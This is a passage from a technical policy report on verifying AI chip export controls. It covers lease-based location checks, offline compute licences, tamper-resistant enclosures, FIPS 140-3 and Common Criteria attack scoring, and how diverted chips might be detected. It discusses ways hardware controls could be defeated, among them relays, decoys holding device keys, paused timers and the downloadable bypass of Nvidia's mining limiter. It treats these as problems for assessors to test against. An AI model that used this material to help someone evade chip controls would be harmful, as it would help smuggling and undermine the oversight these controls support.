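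If everything works as designed, the size of the allowance determines how much computing a smuggler gains. Suppose a regulator grants each chip enough for 90 days of continuous use, and an operator ships 1,000 chips abroad the day after renewal. The new owner gets 89 days from each chip, or 89,000 chip-days of computing. A 10-day allowance would cut that to at most 9,000, but a regulator with a million chips to license would then have to renew 100,000 a day. Computers can easily sign that many files. Deciding whether each chip should still have a licence is harder, because the licence contains no evidence of where the chip is or who uses it. A regulator that renewed automatically would also renew the licences of smuggled chips.

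### Leases that depend on a location check

5G CATS, the radio scheme whose simulated timing was precise enough to expose most long relays, lets a chip compute only while it holds an execution lease. The chip has to keep renewing the lease by passing location checks. The verifier signs each lease, which names the chip and the check it belongs to, so another chip can't use it. A timer inside the chip's package lets the lease expire if challenges stop arriving.

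Rajaraman and colleagues compared leases with the PowerCATS rule, which erases a key after a failed check. They applied both rules to their simulated reply times for 20 honest chips, each checked 1,000 times. The erasure rule permanently disabled 11 of the 20 chips, even with the fast 5G CATS link. With leases, no honest chip lost more than one check interval at a time.

Leases alone would let a chip with a short relay keep working between failures, so the verifier also counts failures. It flags any chip that fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. In the comparison, this rule flagged none of the honest chips. It flagged 14 of the 20 chips with a 50 km relay, and all 20 with a 100 km relay after a median of 374 checks. If the checks were hourly, that would take more than two weeks, and the chip would be computing for nearly all of that time. At 300 km every check failed, and the verifier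 flagged each chip within nine checks.

The comparison is good evidence against permanent erasure but only weak evidence for the exact false-alarm rate. Rajaraman and colleagues used the same replies to set the time limits and to test the rules, which tends to make the rules look more accurate than they are. They also say that 20 runs can't establish the rate in real use. Nobody has built the interlock or its timer, so nobody has tested whether an operator could keep an expired lease working.

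Rajaraman and colleagues leave the length of the lease to whoever deploys the system, and it makes an enormous difference to honest users. Suppose that *N* chips work on one job, each fails a check by chance with probability *p*, and a lease lasts for *k* checks. A chip stops only if it fails all *k* in a row, so the expected number of stoppages per check interval is roughly:

stoppages ≈ *N* × *p*^*k*

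With 10,000 chips, hourly checks and the one-in-a-thousand failure rate that Rajaraman and colleagues chose, a one-hour lease would cause about ten stoppages an hour, so a training job that needs all its chips at once could hardly run. A two-hour lease would cause a stoppage about every four days, and a three-hour lease would cause one about every eleven years. The verifier would lose little by using the three-hour lease, since a smuggled chip would gain only two more hours.

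However, the formula assumes that failures are independent. A broken base station or an outage at the verifier's computers would affect every chip at a site together, and if the repair took four hours, chips with three-hour leases would all stop. To protect against a day-long outage, the lease would have to last more than a day. Even a lease that long seems reasonable as a defense against smugglers, because one day of computing is worth little compared with the chip.

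### Clocks, counters and renewal

Offline licences and execution leases can both fail without a forged signature, because both depend on a measurement the chip makes itself.

| | Offline licence | Execution lease |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip measures | Work done since renewal | Time since the last passed check |
| How the measurement could fail | The counter loses work or counts too slowly | The timer pauses or runs too slowly |
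| If the chip loses its connection | It runs until the allowance is used up | It stops when the lease expires |
| If someone diverts the chip | It runs until the allowance is used up | It stops when the lease expires, unless a relay deceives the location check |
| If the issuer's signing key leaks | Anyone with the key can write licences | Anyone with the key can write leases |

The counter has to keep its total through every restart and power failure. Some kinds of permanent memory wear out if the chip writes to them too often, so a designer may save the total only occasionally. A power failure could then erase the count of any work done since the last save. An assessor should interrupt the power at many random moments, compare the counter with an independent record of the work, and treat any loss beyond the designer's stated margin as a failure. The comparison should also cover different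 kinds of work, since a chip can do very different amounts of useful computing in the same number of clock cycles.

Timers need similar tests at different temperatures and after long periods without power. A timer that stops while the chip is off would let an operator store the chip for months and then use the rest of its lease. This would be harmless with a three-hour lease but more serious with a three-month one. The operator must not be able to influence the timer by much, but the timer doesn't need to be especially accurate, because running 1 percent slow adds less than two minutes to a three-hour lease.

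Renewal creates the greatest risk for honest users. A company with valid licences could lose its computing power because the regulator's office was closed, a diplomatic dispute delayed the paperwork, or a criminal attacked the server that issues leases. A pilot should therefore switch off the issuing system without warning and measure how many compliant chips stop, how soon they stop, and how long they take to recover. O'Gara and colleagues' throttle could slow the chips before they stop, which would give operators time to fix the problem.

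A licence or lease system would also be politically difficult, because it would give somebody the power to disable chips by withholding renewal. The Star reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors after American calls for location checks, and Nvidia has responded to such concerns by stressing that its GPUs have no kill switch. The Chip Security Act would not require a licence or lease system, so one would more likely come from a treaty, or from a seller who makes it a condition of supplying chips the buyer could not otherwise get.

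### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what customers compute on millions of gaming cards. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying cards faster than the company could make them, it announced that the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed, without affecting games. Nvidia said a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. In May 2021, it extended the limit to several other cards.

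The limit first failed less than a month after the RTX 3060 went on sale, when Nvidia accidentally published a driver containing internal development code that lifted it on some systems. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. Other software had recovered part of the lost speed by May 2022, when the mining company NiceHash offered a free program that restored full speed on most of the limited cards without laboratory equipment. This suggests that testers should measure what a restricted chip can still do, not just check whether the restriction is present. The limit lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

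The limit therefore remained partly effective for about 15 months, which has some value if the aim is to make something less profitable for a while. But its failure was a class break, meaning that once one group had done the difficult work, anyone with an affected card could download the result.

That lesson carries over to data-centre chips, where a state or a laboratory could do the difficult work and resellers could copy it. The accidental driver is relevant to these chips too, because signature checks can't protect a control if the maker signs the wrong file. An assessor should therefore examine how Nvidia keeps internal versions apart from public ones, and whether ordinary chips would run the internal ones. Nvidia's description also made the exchange between driver, chip and firmware sound strong, which is a reason to be careful with similar descriptions of current products.

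Other features of the case applied only to gaming cards. Nvidia sold the cards through shops to people it didn't know, had no contract with the buyers about mining, and received no reports that would have shown the limit had failed. A cloud provider that buys thousands of GPUs depends on Nvidia for future orders and may have inspectors on its site. Data-centre chips are also too expensive for most hobbyists to experiment on, but the people who can afford them may have professional laboratories. It's hard to say which group of attackers is more dangerous, because the hobbyists were numerous and published what they found, whereas a state would probably keep a successful method secret.

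Limiting Ethereum mining was also easier than banning certain kinds of AI training would be, because mining was a single, publicly documented calculation that every miner had to perform in the same way. AI developers can change their models, software and the order of their calculations, and much of what a GPU does in forbidden training is identical to what it does in permitted work. Offline licences avoid this problem because the chip only has to count its work, without identifying what kind of work it is. But the regulator then has to decide in advance who should get an allowance, because the count does not show whether a chip is being used by a weather forecaster or a weapons laboratory.

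## How is resistance to physical tampering built and tested?

Device keys, signed firmware and licence counters protect a chip only if its operator can't open the hardware and read or change what is inside. Engineers use three kinds of protection against this. Tamper evidence shows afterwards that somebody interfered, as when an intruder has to break a numbered seal to lift the lid of a server. Tamper resistance makes interfering difficult, for instance by burying a circuit board in hard epoxy. Tamper response makes the device react to interference. For example, a bank's cryptographic module may erase its keys when a drill breaks a wire in the casing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses as extreme as permanent self-destruction.

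Tamper evidence works only if a trustworthy person examines the device later, so protecting a chip that is already in a forbidden country requires tamper resistance and tamper response.

### Attacks on the board and attacks on the silicon

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, reviews more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and distinguishes them from attacks on silicon. A board attack adds, removes or replaces components, or interferes with the signals between them. A silicon attack reads or changes the transistors and wiring inside a chip.

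Attacks on a circuit board are much cheaper than attacks on a chip. A board's features are a hundred to a million times larger, so simpler tools are enough to reach them. Boards are also easier to understand, because they have at most thousands of components, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors. The inexpensive attacks that exposed keys on server processors in 2025 were board attacks.

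Cryptography can prevent many physical attacks without a sealed box. If two chips verify each other's identity and encrypt everything they exchange, someone listening to the wire between them learns very little and can't alter a message unnoticed. The attacker then has to tamper with the inside of a chip. Harrison and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of protection because engineers understand it well and it works however small or well hidden the attacker's device is.

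For parts that can't do cryptography, such as power regulators and reset lines, a designer has to detect the tampering itself, either by measuring changes in the board's electrical properties or by inspecting images of the board. These parts include much of what a usage control might rely on, such as a sensor that measures power consumption or a switch that cuts power.

Tamper detection can be offline or online. Offline detection checks a board at one moment, with laboratory instruments or an X-ray machine, so it could reveal changes to a chip that an operator has sent back for examination. It doesn't protect a chip on the operator's workbench. That requires online detection, in which sensors are built into the system and keep running.

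Evidence that such sensors work is limited. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and no comprehensive study of how much the readings vary with temperature or between untouched boards. Most researchers instead report that their method detected certain example attacks, which differ from study to study. A sensor that found every probe in one laboratory might miss a smaller probe. An assessor should therefore ask for the share of attacks that the sensor detects and the share of untouched boards that it wrongly flags, both measured on many boards at different temperatures. Many methods also need a trusted sample for comparison, so someone would have to set aside untouched boards before export.

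Testers should look for design and implementation mistakes before they measure how well sensors detect a probe. Such mistakes were the main reason people with physical access and modest equipment repeatedly took control of the first two generations of Microsoft's Xbox. Harrison and colleagues say the final version of the second-generation console, in which Microsoft had corrected many of these mistakes, is widely considered secure against physical attacks.

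Microsoft did not plan for silicon attacks on the later Xbox One because they cost more than several video games, which was about all an attacker stood to gain. An AI chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so its designer can't dismiss silicon attacks for the same reason.

### Why an AI accelerator is hard to seal

A payment module can be sealed in solid resin because it gives off little heat. Nvidia's B200 AI chip, by contrast, gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG series. That heat has to get past the protective barrier. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while a barrier around both needs openings for air or liquid.

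Data also has to cross the enclosure's boundary. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs, and every connection is a gap an attacker could try to use. Encrypting the traffic makes it useless to an eavesdropper but takes computing power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates very roughly that encrypting all the traffic between GPUs would take about 3 percent of an H100's capacity, and encrypting all the traffic to its memory about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead, but the higher figure for memory is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

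If technicians can open an enclosure for repairs, attackers can learn to open it too, so ideally nobody would open it after it left the factory. Suppose each accelerator has a 5 percent chance of needing repair in a given year. An enclosure with eight accelerators then has a 34 percent chance of needing at least one repair, and one with 72, the number in some of Nvidia's racks, has a 97.5 percent chance. Designers could include spare accelerators so that the system keeps working after a few failures. This is easier where all the chips connect through central switches than in a grid, like the one Google uses for its own AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

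A false trigger also costs much more in an accelerator than in a payment module, which the owner can usually replace or load with new keys. If the tamper response destroys the accelerator, a faulty sensor can destroy one that nobody has attacked. Suppose that one enclosure in 10,000 triggers by mistake each year. With a million chips in separate enclosures, owners would lose about 100 chips a year, or $3 million at an assumed $30,000 each. With 72 chips per enclosure, the average loss would be the same, but each false trigger would destroy 72 chips and stop a whole rack.

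These false triggers would also be clustered. An AI chip's temperature and power use, which tamper sensors monitor, change sharply when a training run starts or stops. A threshold that is safe for a bank's module might therefore be unworkable for an accelerator, and a badly chosen one could cause false triggers across an entire data centre on the same day.

### The enclosure that flexHEG proposes

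The flexHEG designers have not decided whether the enclosure should surround a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of servers or a rack. A large enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but an attacker who defeats it gains many chips at once. A chip-level enclosure would probably force attackers to use advanced laboratory tools, and the maker could add it before the chip passes through several other companies. The designers think a combination may be best, since an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring those tools to the inner one.

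For cooling, they suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any direct line of sight into the enclosure. Radio sensors would monitor the foam's shape. A liquid-cooled enclosure could have its own closed loop, which passes heat to a second loop outside without exchanging liquid.

The usual way to detect a breach is to embed a fine conductor in the enclosure's walls and continuously measure its electrical properties, which change if it is cut or moved. A radio signal inside the enclosure could also detect a breach, although a prototype of this had been tested only with metal probes. Other sensors would look for lasers, radiation, and abnormal voltages or temperatures. Several sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so that disabling one does not prevent it.

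How an enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what the attacker wants. If the enclosure protects secrets, such as a company's AI model, erasing the keys and data is enough, as long as the owner also learns that the device is no longer trustworthy. But a smuggler may want only the computing power, and might not mind if wiping the device key stops the chip from proving its identity. To enforce a usage control, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can remove the control.

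*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes three ways to disable a chip in response to tampering. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical parts of the chip. This would not require changes to the main die, so it could suit existing products. In new chips only, the maker could instead build in thousands or millions of antifuses, which are tiny switches that close permanently. The most experimental option is to add a small amount of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the chip.

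An enclosure could also work without a battery by using a physically unclonable function. Its key would come from the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall, so damaging the wall would destroy the key. However, generating the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the accelerator needs it, for example, to decrypt its firmware. If one employee of the chipmaker leaked an unencrypted copy of that firmware, attackers could use it on every chip, which would be a class break.

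Active sensors need power even when the server is unplugged, so they rely on batteries, which eventually run out. If the enclosure does nothing when its battery dies, an attacker only has to wait. If it treats a dead battery as an attack, an owner who leaves spare chips in a warehouse for too long will lose them. An assessor should find out which response the designer chose and test it.

A saboteur could also trigger a destructive tamper response deliberately. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper detection completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. That would prevent a hacker from destroying a data centre over the internet, but an employee could still trigger the response by drilling into the hardware.

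No complete flexHEG enclosure around an AI accelerator appears to exist. The nearest products are cryptographic modules. In June 2025, IBM and Private Machines were together selling four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such modules. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but researchers have broken an older IBM module, and neither company publishes much about how its protection works. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is hard to estimate.

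### What FIPS 140-3 tests

The current version, FIPS 140-3, applies to cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), and Canada also accepts it. Each of its four levels adds requirements to the one below. The table combines *FIPS 140-3*, a summary by the consultancy Corsec, with details from AMD's *Physical Security* and from the security company Utimaco (2021), which reproduces the previous version's requirements.

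| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as a seal |
| 3 | Detection and response when someone opens a cover or door; any seals individually identifiable; protection against abnormal conditions, or tests showing that they do no harm |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and against deliberately caused errors |

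"Abnormal conditions" here means temperatures and voltages outside the module's normal range, which an attacker may use to make it malfunction. Test methods for these conditions are still developing. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance on environmental testing dated 20 November 2026.

At the upper levels, a module must immediately erase unprotected keys and other secrets in response to tampering. This suits a bank, which loses little if a thief gets a blank module. But an AI chip could erase its keys and still run at full speed, so even a Level 4 rating would not show that an enclosure can enforce a usage control.

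Most of the testing checks whether a module conforms to the standard. For each requirement in the standard, the vendor has to supply specified evidence and the laboratory has to perform specified tests. NIST adapts these evidence and test requirements from an international standard. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* groups the work into reading the vendor's documents, inspecting source code and operating the module. *Cryptographic Testing*, from the testing laboratory atsec, also describes the laboratory's service as conformance testing.

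Testers do attempt some attacks, and may try to remove a tamper-evident sticker without leaving a trace. (NIST left such physical tests out of its project to automate the process because of their nature.) But testers only have to establish whether the module meets the requirement. They don't have to find the cheapest attack or estimate how much less a second attack would cost than the first. A pass is therefore good evidence that a module has a certain protection, but weak evidence of how hard that protection is to defeat.

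An assessor should also check which version of FIPS 140 a certificate covers. According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, so a product advertised as "FIPS Level 4" may no longer have an active certificate.

### How Common Criteria rates an attack

Common Criteria is an international certification scheme that gives testers more freedom to attack. The developer first states what the product should protect and under what conditions. A laboratory then examines the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work.

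Vulnerability analysis, the part of the scheme that matters most here, has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At each level, the laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them, and the product has to withstand attackers up to a given strength. This strength is "basic" at the two lowest levels and "enhanced-basic" at AVA_VAN.3. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), which describes a draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips, links AVA_VAN.4 to "moderate" attackers and AVA_VAN.5 to "high" ones.

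Evaluators call an attacker's strength "attack potential", and for smart cards they calculate it with a points table. The EU's current version is in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This version has applied since 16 December 2025, according to the accompanying web page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024).

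Evaluators score two phases of an attack separately. Identification means finding the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another copy of the product, and evaluators assume that a different person does this using the first team's written instructions. ENISA calls this assumption the worst case, because rival criminals may not share such instructions. The two scores add up to the attack potential, and a higher total means a harder attack.

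Five factors count in both phases: the time the attack takes, the attacker's expertise, how closely guarded the necessary information is, how many samples the attacker needs, and the equipment. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is "standard", up to €200,000 "specialised", and above that "bespoke". A sixth factor, which counts only in the identification phase, covers special samples that have some protections switched off or contain secrets the tester already knows. A real attacker would have to steal these samples or get them from an insider.

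Evaluators have to consider a catalogue of known attacks, and ENISA encourages them to search for new ones. This is much closer to an open-ended attack than FIPS 140-3 testing is. But ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new smart-card chip at the highest level, so an attacker with three years could find something the laboratory had no time to look for.

### Scoring a laboratory attack

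Suppose a laboratory extracts the device key from an AI chip. The work takes one to four months, relies on documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement, and uses up 20 chips while the team learns. A less skilled team can then follow the laboratory's instructions to do the same to another chip in under a week, with similar equipment. The attack is invented, but the points come from ENISA's table for smart cards.

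| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One to four months | 5 | One day to one week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Restricted | 2 | Nothing beyond the instructions | 0 |
| Samples | 10 to 29 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special samples | Not needed | 0 | Not applicable | – |
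| Total | | 16 | | 10 |

The total is 26. ENISA's bands are 16 to 20 for Basic, 21 to 24 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 for Moderate, and 31 or more for High. If this is the easiest attack anyone finds, the chip has Moderate resistance. It would pass the vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.4 and fail at AVA_VAN.5.

Small changes in the facts can change the level. If every chip of that design shared the same key, the instructions would already contain it, so repeating the attack would add no points and the total would fall to 16, or Basic. If each chip had its own key but a layman could extract it in under an hour with standard equipment, the total would be 18, also Basic.

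A chip's level also depends on how a laboratory judges its packaging. When a developer counts the package as part of the protection, ENISA allows extra points for the effort of removing it. A package that is likely to fatally damage the chip when removed adds three points, for a total of 29, which is still Moderate. One that takes several experts and rare custom-made tools to remove adds six, for a total of 32, which is High. Nobody has published a test that involved opening a modern AI accelerator to find out which description fits, so two competent laboratories could easily disagree about a chip's level.

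Special samples let the laboratory save time without making the product look weaker than it is. The evaluator scores the attack both with and without them and normally uses the lower total. If the maker's closely held test chips cut the search to less than a month and the number of ordinary chips to below ten, that would lower the score by three points, but access to such samples would add five. The total would be 28, so the evaluator would keep the original 26.

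Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out. That's reasonable for smart cards, because laboratories have decades of experience with them. An estimate for AI chips would have little experience to draw on, so it would be worth paying a second team to follow the instructions on fresh chips.

### What these schemes leave out

Existing schemes do consider the owner as an attacker. Smart-card evaluators assume that the attacker has bought the product and can study it without a time limit. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a companion scoring method from European certification bodies, covers tachographs, which record lorry drivers' time at the wheel and whose records the lorry's owner may well want to be false.

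But a chip's operator also chooses the building, the network and the rest of the server, and can refuse updates or delay inspectors. Product evaluators usually assume that the customer will respect conditions of use covering these matters. Assessors of a location or usage control have to assume that a dishonest customer will violate them.

Neither scheme rates a claim about location, and even the best physical protection can't detect a relay, because nobody has to touch the chip.

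Evaluations also tend to cover only one product, while an AI server combines processors, network cards and management controllers from several makers. Common Criteria partly addresses this with composite evaluation, which lets a laboratory rely on the certificate of an underlying chip while it tests the software on top. That could help with a GPU and its firmware, but it would be harder to apply to a server whose operator replaces failed parts every month, since each replacement might make the server differ from the one the laboratory examined.

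The points table is also poorly suited to fleets, because it adds the score for finding an attack to the score for repeating it. Suppose one attack scores 20 for finding and 6 for repeating, and each repeat takes under an hour. Another scores 12 and 14, and each repeat takes more than a month. Both total 26, so both are rated Moderate. Applied to 10,000 chips one after another, the first attack would take at most 10,000 hours, or just over a year of continuous work, and the second would take more than 800 years.

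The table also gives no points for access when an attacker uses nine samples, because nine smart cards cost almost nothing. Nine AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $270,000, and a piece of equipment at that price would fall in the table's most expensive category.

At the other extreme, the table underestimates the resources a state could have. ENISA treats an attack as impractical, and rates the product High, if finding the attack takes more than a certain number of samples. That limit depends on how many units the maker produces but never exceeds 2,000. A state that had obtained 100,000 chips could use up 2,000 in research and still have 98 percent of them. The longest time band starts at four months, and a state might work on a chip for years. High is also the top of the scale, so a product that costs $1 million to attack can get the same rating as one that costs $500 million.

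### Adapting the schemes or writing a new standard

The best argument for adapting the existing schemes is that new ones would take too long. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce two years from enactment to assess tampering, and standards take much longer. NIST published FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and certificates under the previous version moved to the historical list only in September 2026, seven and a half years later.

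Existing schemes also have working laboratories, trained evaluators, and rules for handling confidential designs. Others have already borrowed from them. For example, PSA Certified (2020), from a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, lists the smart-card scoring method among its references. The companion method for security boxes covers hardware security modules, which are sealed computers that guard keys and resemble an enclosed accelerator more closely than smart cards do. It doesn't seem especially difficult to adapt the scoring table so that it reports the two phases separately, includes the price of the samples the attacker uses up, and replaces the single High band with several budgets.

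The case for a new standard is that adapting the table would fix only the scoring. Officials might still take a familiar certificate as assurance about things the laboratory never tested, including where the chip is. Testers would have to evaluate the whole arrangement instead of a single product, including the landmark servers, the register of chips, and the people who follow up alarms. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as success when the device is intact but its evidence is false.

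Secret evidence is also a problem when governments don't trust each other. Under Common Criteria, the maker, the laboratory and the certification body keep sensitive details to themselves, and ENISA refers anyone who wants fuller descriptions of the attacks to the certification bodies. This secrecy is sensible for bank cards, but a state relying on another country's chips to verify a treaty would be unlikely to accept a certificate without seeing the evidence behind it. Petrie and colleagues therefore want flexHEG designs to be fully open source and auditable.

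For export controls, adapting the existing methods seems better than writing a new standard. Commerce could use them to test the chip and its enclosure, and add separate tests for relays and for the verifier's systems. For a treaty, a new standard would probably be worth waiting for, because accelerators don't yet have enclosures that could pass it. Each side would also want its own laboratory to open and destroy randomly chosen chips, and no existing certificate provides for that.

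## Would a defeated control be noticed?

A control that an operator can defeat may still deter smuggling if the verifier soon finds out. For example, a cloud operator that needs more chips next year has a lot to lose if its defeat of a control is discovered after three months. A control that almost nobody can defeat is in some ways more dangerous if its defeat leaves no trace, because the verifier will keep trusting it after somebody succeeds. Avellar and Grunewald think that no single check is impossible to evade, but that a check is still worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. AI Frontiers points out that such a check also helps regulators decide where to send their few investigators.

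Repeating a check makes some defeats much easier to find. Suppose a relay has a 20 percent chance each month of producing replies slow enough to raise suspicion. The chance that it does so at least once in a year is 93 percent. But repetition helps only against defeats that sometimes go wrong. If a decoy has a copy of the device key and always answers in time, repeating the check will reveal nothing new. Testers who defeat a control should therefore record what evidence they left and whether it would appear again in later checks.

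### Why a silent chip proves little

If an operator switches off a reporting control, the verifier gets no reply, but a power cut has the same effect. The table lists the main innocent reasons for a missing reply and evidence that could support each one.

| Reason | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Transport | The carrier's records, or a tracker in the shipment |
| Storage | A visit at which inspectors switch on a random sample |
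| Repair | The maker's record of the fault and the replacement |
| Isolated network | Periodic audits on site |
| Outage | Records from the network or power company |

Repairs account for few silent chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent of the GPUs were physically replaced each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 450 replacements a year. If each replacement silenced a chip for two weeks, about 17 chips would be silent for this reason at any time.

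Transport and storage are a much bigger problem, because a chip can't respond to a landmark until someone installs it and connects it to a network. If exporters shipped another 20,000 chips a year and each took six weeks to enter service, about 2,300 would be unable to respond at any time. (The two weeks, the 20,000 chips and the six weeks are assumptions.) A few dozen diverted chips would be easy to overlook among them.

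Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they consider at high risk of diversion. A tracker works without any response from the chip, so it can cover the stage at which timed checks are useless. However, it only shows where the tracker itself went, so somebody still has to confirm that the chips went with it.

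Data centres that stay off the internet for security never report to the verifier. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, points to periodic on-site audits as the option for them. The verifier learns nothing between audits, so if audits were annual, an operator could move chips the day after the auditors left and go undetected for almost twelve months.

A verifier therefore needs a time limit for each explanation of a missing chip, after which it investigates anyway. The limits can't all be short, since a shipment may spend weeks at sea, and a dishonest operator will choose the explanation with the longest limit. If outages are allowed two days and storage six months, the operator will tend to report missing chips as in storage.

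### How many alarms would be real?

The false-alarm problem gets worse as diversion becomes rarer. In a hypothetical example, a verifier checks 100,000 chips, only 50 of which have been diverted. As in the earlier example of a million chips, the check flags 90 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

| | Chips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 50 | 45 |
| Compliant | 99,950 | about 100 |
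| Total | 100,000 | about 145 |

Only 45 of the 145 alarms, or 31 percent, are real, compared with nearly half in the earlier example. Even a check that caught every diverted chip would hardly change this share, because it would add only five real alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 50 false ones.

Adding a second check can help more than either improvement. Suppose the verifier follows up all 145 alarms with a short-notice video inspection that confirms 80 percent of the real diversions and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false alarms. That would leave 36 real cases and about five false ones, so inspectors who visited every site would rarely waste a trip. However, 14 of the 50 diverted chips would go undetected, because the first check missed five and the second wrongly cleared nine.

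The example treats each chip separately, but smugglers would usually move whole servers. Fifty chips fill about six eight-GPU servers, which might all come from one customer. Forty-five alarms at one site would stand out among a hundred scattered across many countries, so a verifier should count alarms by site and by owner as well as by chip. But an outage also produces a cluster of alarms at one site.

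### Waiting for repeated misses

The 5G scheme's rule of flagging a chip only after 9 or more misses in its last 1,000 checks makes false alarms much rarer. An honest chip should have about one miss in that many checks. If the misses are independent, the chance of nine or more is approximately:

P(9 or more) ≈ e⁻¹ × (1/9! + 1/10! + 1/11! + …) ≈ 0.0000011

This agrees with the false-alarm rate of about one in a million per 1,000 checks that Rajaraman and colleagues give.

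The difference for a large fleet is enormous. With 100,000 honest chips and hourly checks, a verifier who raised an alarm at every miss would have about 100 false alarms an hour. Under the repeated-miss rule, it would have roughly seven a year. (Multiplying one in a million by the number of chips and six-week periods gives only about one a year, but the count covers the *last* 1,000 checks, so it moves forward every hour and gives each chip many overlapping chances to reach nine.)

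The rule is weakest against short relays. In the simulation, a 50 km relay made a chip miss 0.95 percent of its checks, barely more than the 0.9 percent that triggers a flag, so the rule failed to flag 6 of the 20 chips with a relay of that length. Rajaraman and colleagues expect that a longer run would catch more of them.

The one-in-a-million figure also depends on misses being independent, which they won't be during an outage. Rajaraman and colleagues expect one 5G cell to serve hundreds to thousands of chips. Suppose a cell serves 2,000 chips, the base station fails for nine hours, and the verifier counts a missing reply as a miss. With hourly checks, all 2,000 chips would reach nine misses on the same day. That one failure would cause 2,000 false alarms, compared with seven a year across the whole fleet when misses are independent.

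The simulation could not have revealed this problem because each simulated cell served only one chip. No honest chip in it had more than four misses, and the misses showed no sign of clustering.

One remedy is to count misses shared by a whole site as one event. But the operator controls the site's power and much of its network, so a verifier who forgives every shared outage again relies on the operator's honesty. The 5G scheme has an advantage here because a licensed carrier runs the cell, and its records could confirm that the base station failed. With a timed check over the ordinary internet, there may be no independent party to confirm an outage.

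Counting late and missing replies separately would also help, because a broken base station returns nothing, while a relay returns correctly signed replies that are slightly too slow. In a trial, the assessor could schedule outages of different lengths and delay the replies from a few chips when service returns. The assessor would then measure how many of the other chips the verifier flags and whether it still finds the delayed ones.

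### The replica servers

The best-documented attempt to deceive inspectors allegedly relied on non-working replicas and didn't involve breaking a chip. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment alleging that three men affiliated with Super Micro used thousands of these replicas in rented storage to mislead the company's own auditors, and later used some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection.

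The department stresses that the indictment contains only allegations. One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The company itself is not a defendant.

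The inspectors were supposed to be looking at servers in storage, where a timed location check would not have helped either. A landmark would have received no replies, and the owner could have explained that the servers were switched off. Physical checks are therefore needed more in storage than in an operating data centre, and they have to establish more than the number of boxes and the serial numbers on them.

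The visits also came late. The indictment alleges the diversion of about $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, but Super Micro's audit was in August and the Commerce inspection was in December. Even if inspectors had identified the replicas immediately, most of a year's shipments could already have been out of reach.

Both physical and remote checks have to confirm that the same working chip is present. Counting servers shows only that objects with the right labels are in the building, and a signature sent to a landmark shows only that some device with the right key can answer quickly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then requesting an attestation from a powered-on chip. Switching on one randomly chosen server would expose a warehouse full of replicas. Warehouses rarely have the power and cooling to run AI servers, so inspectors would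 need to bring suitable equipment or take the server somewhere that has it.

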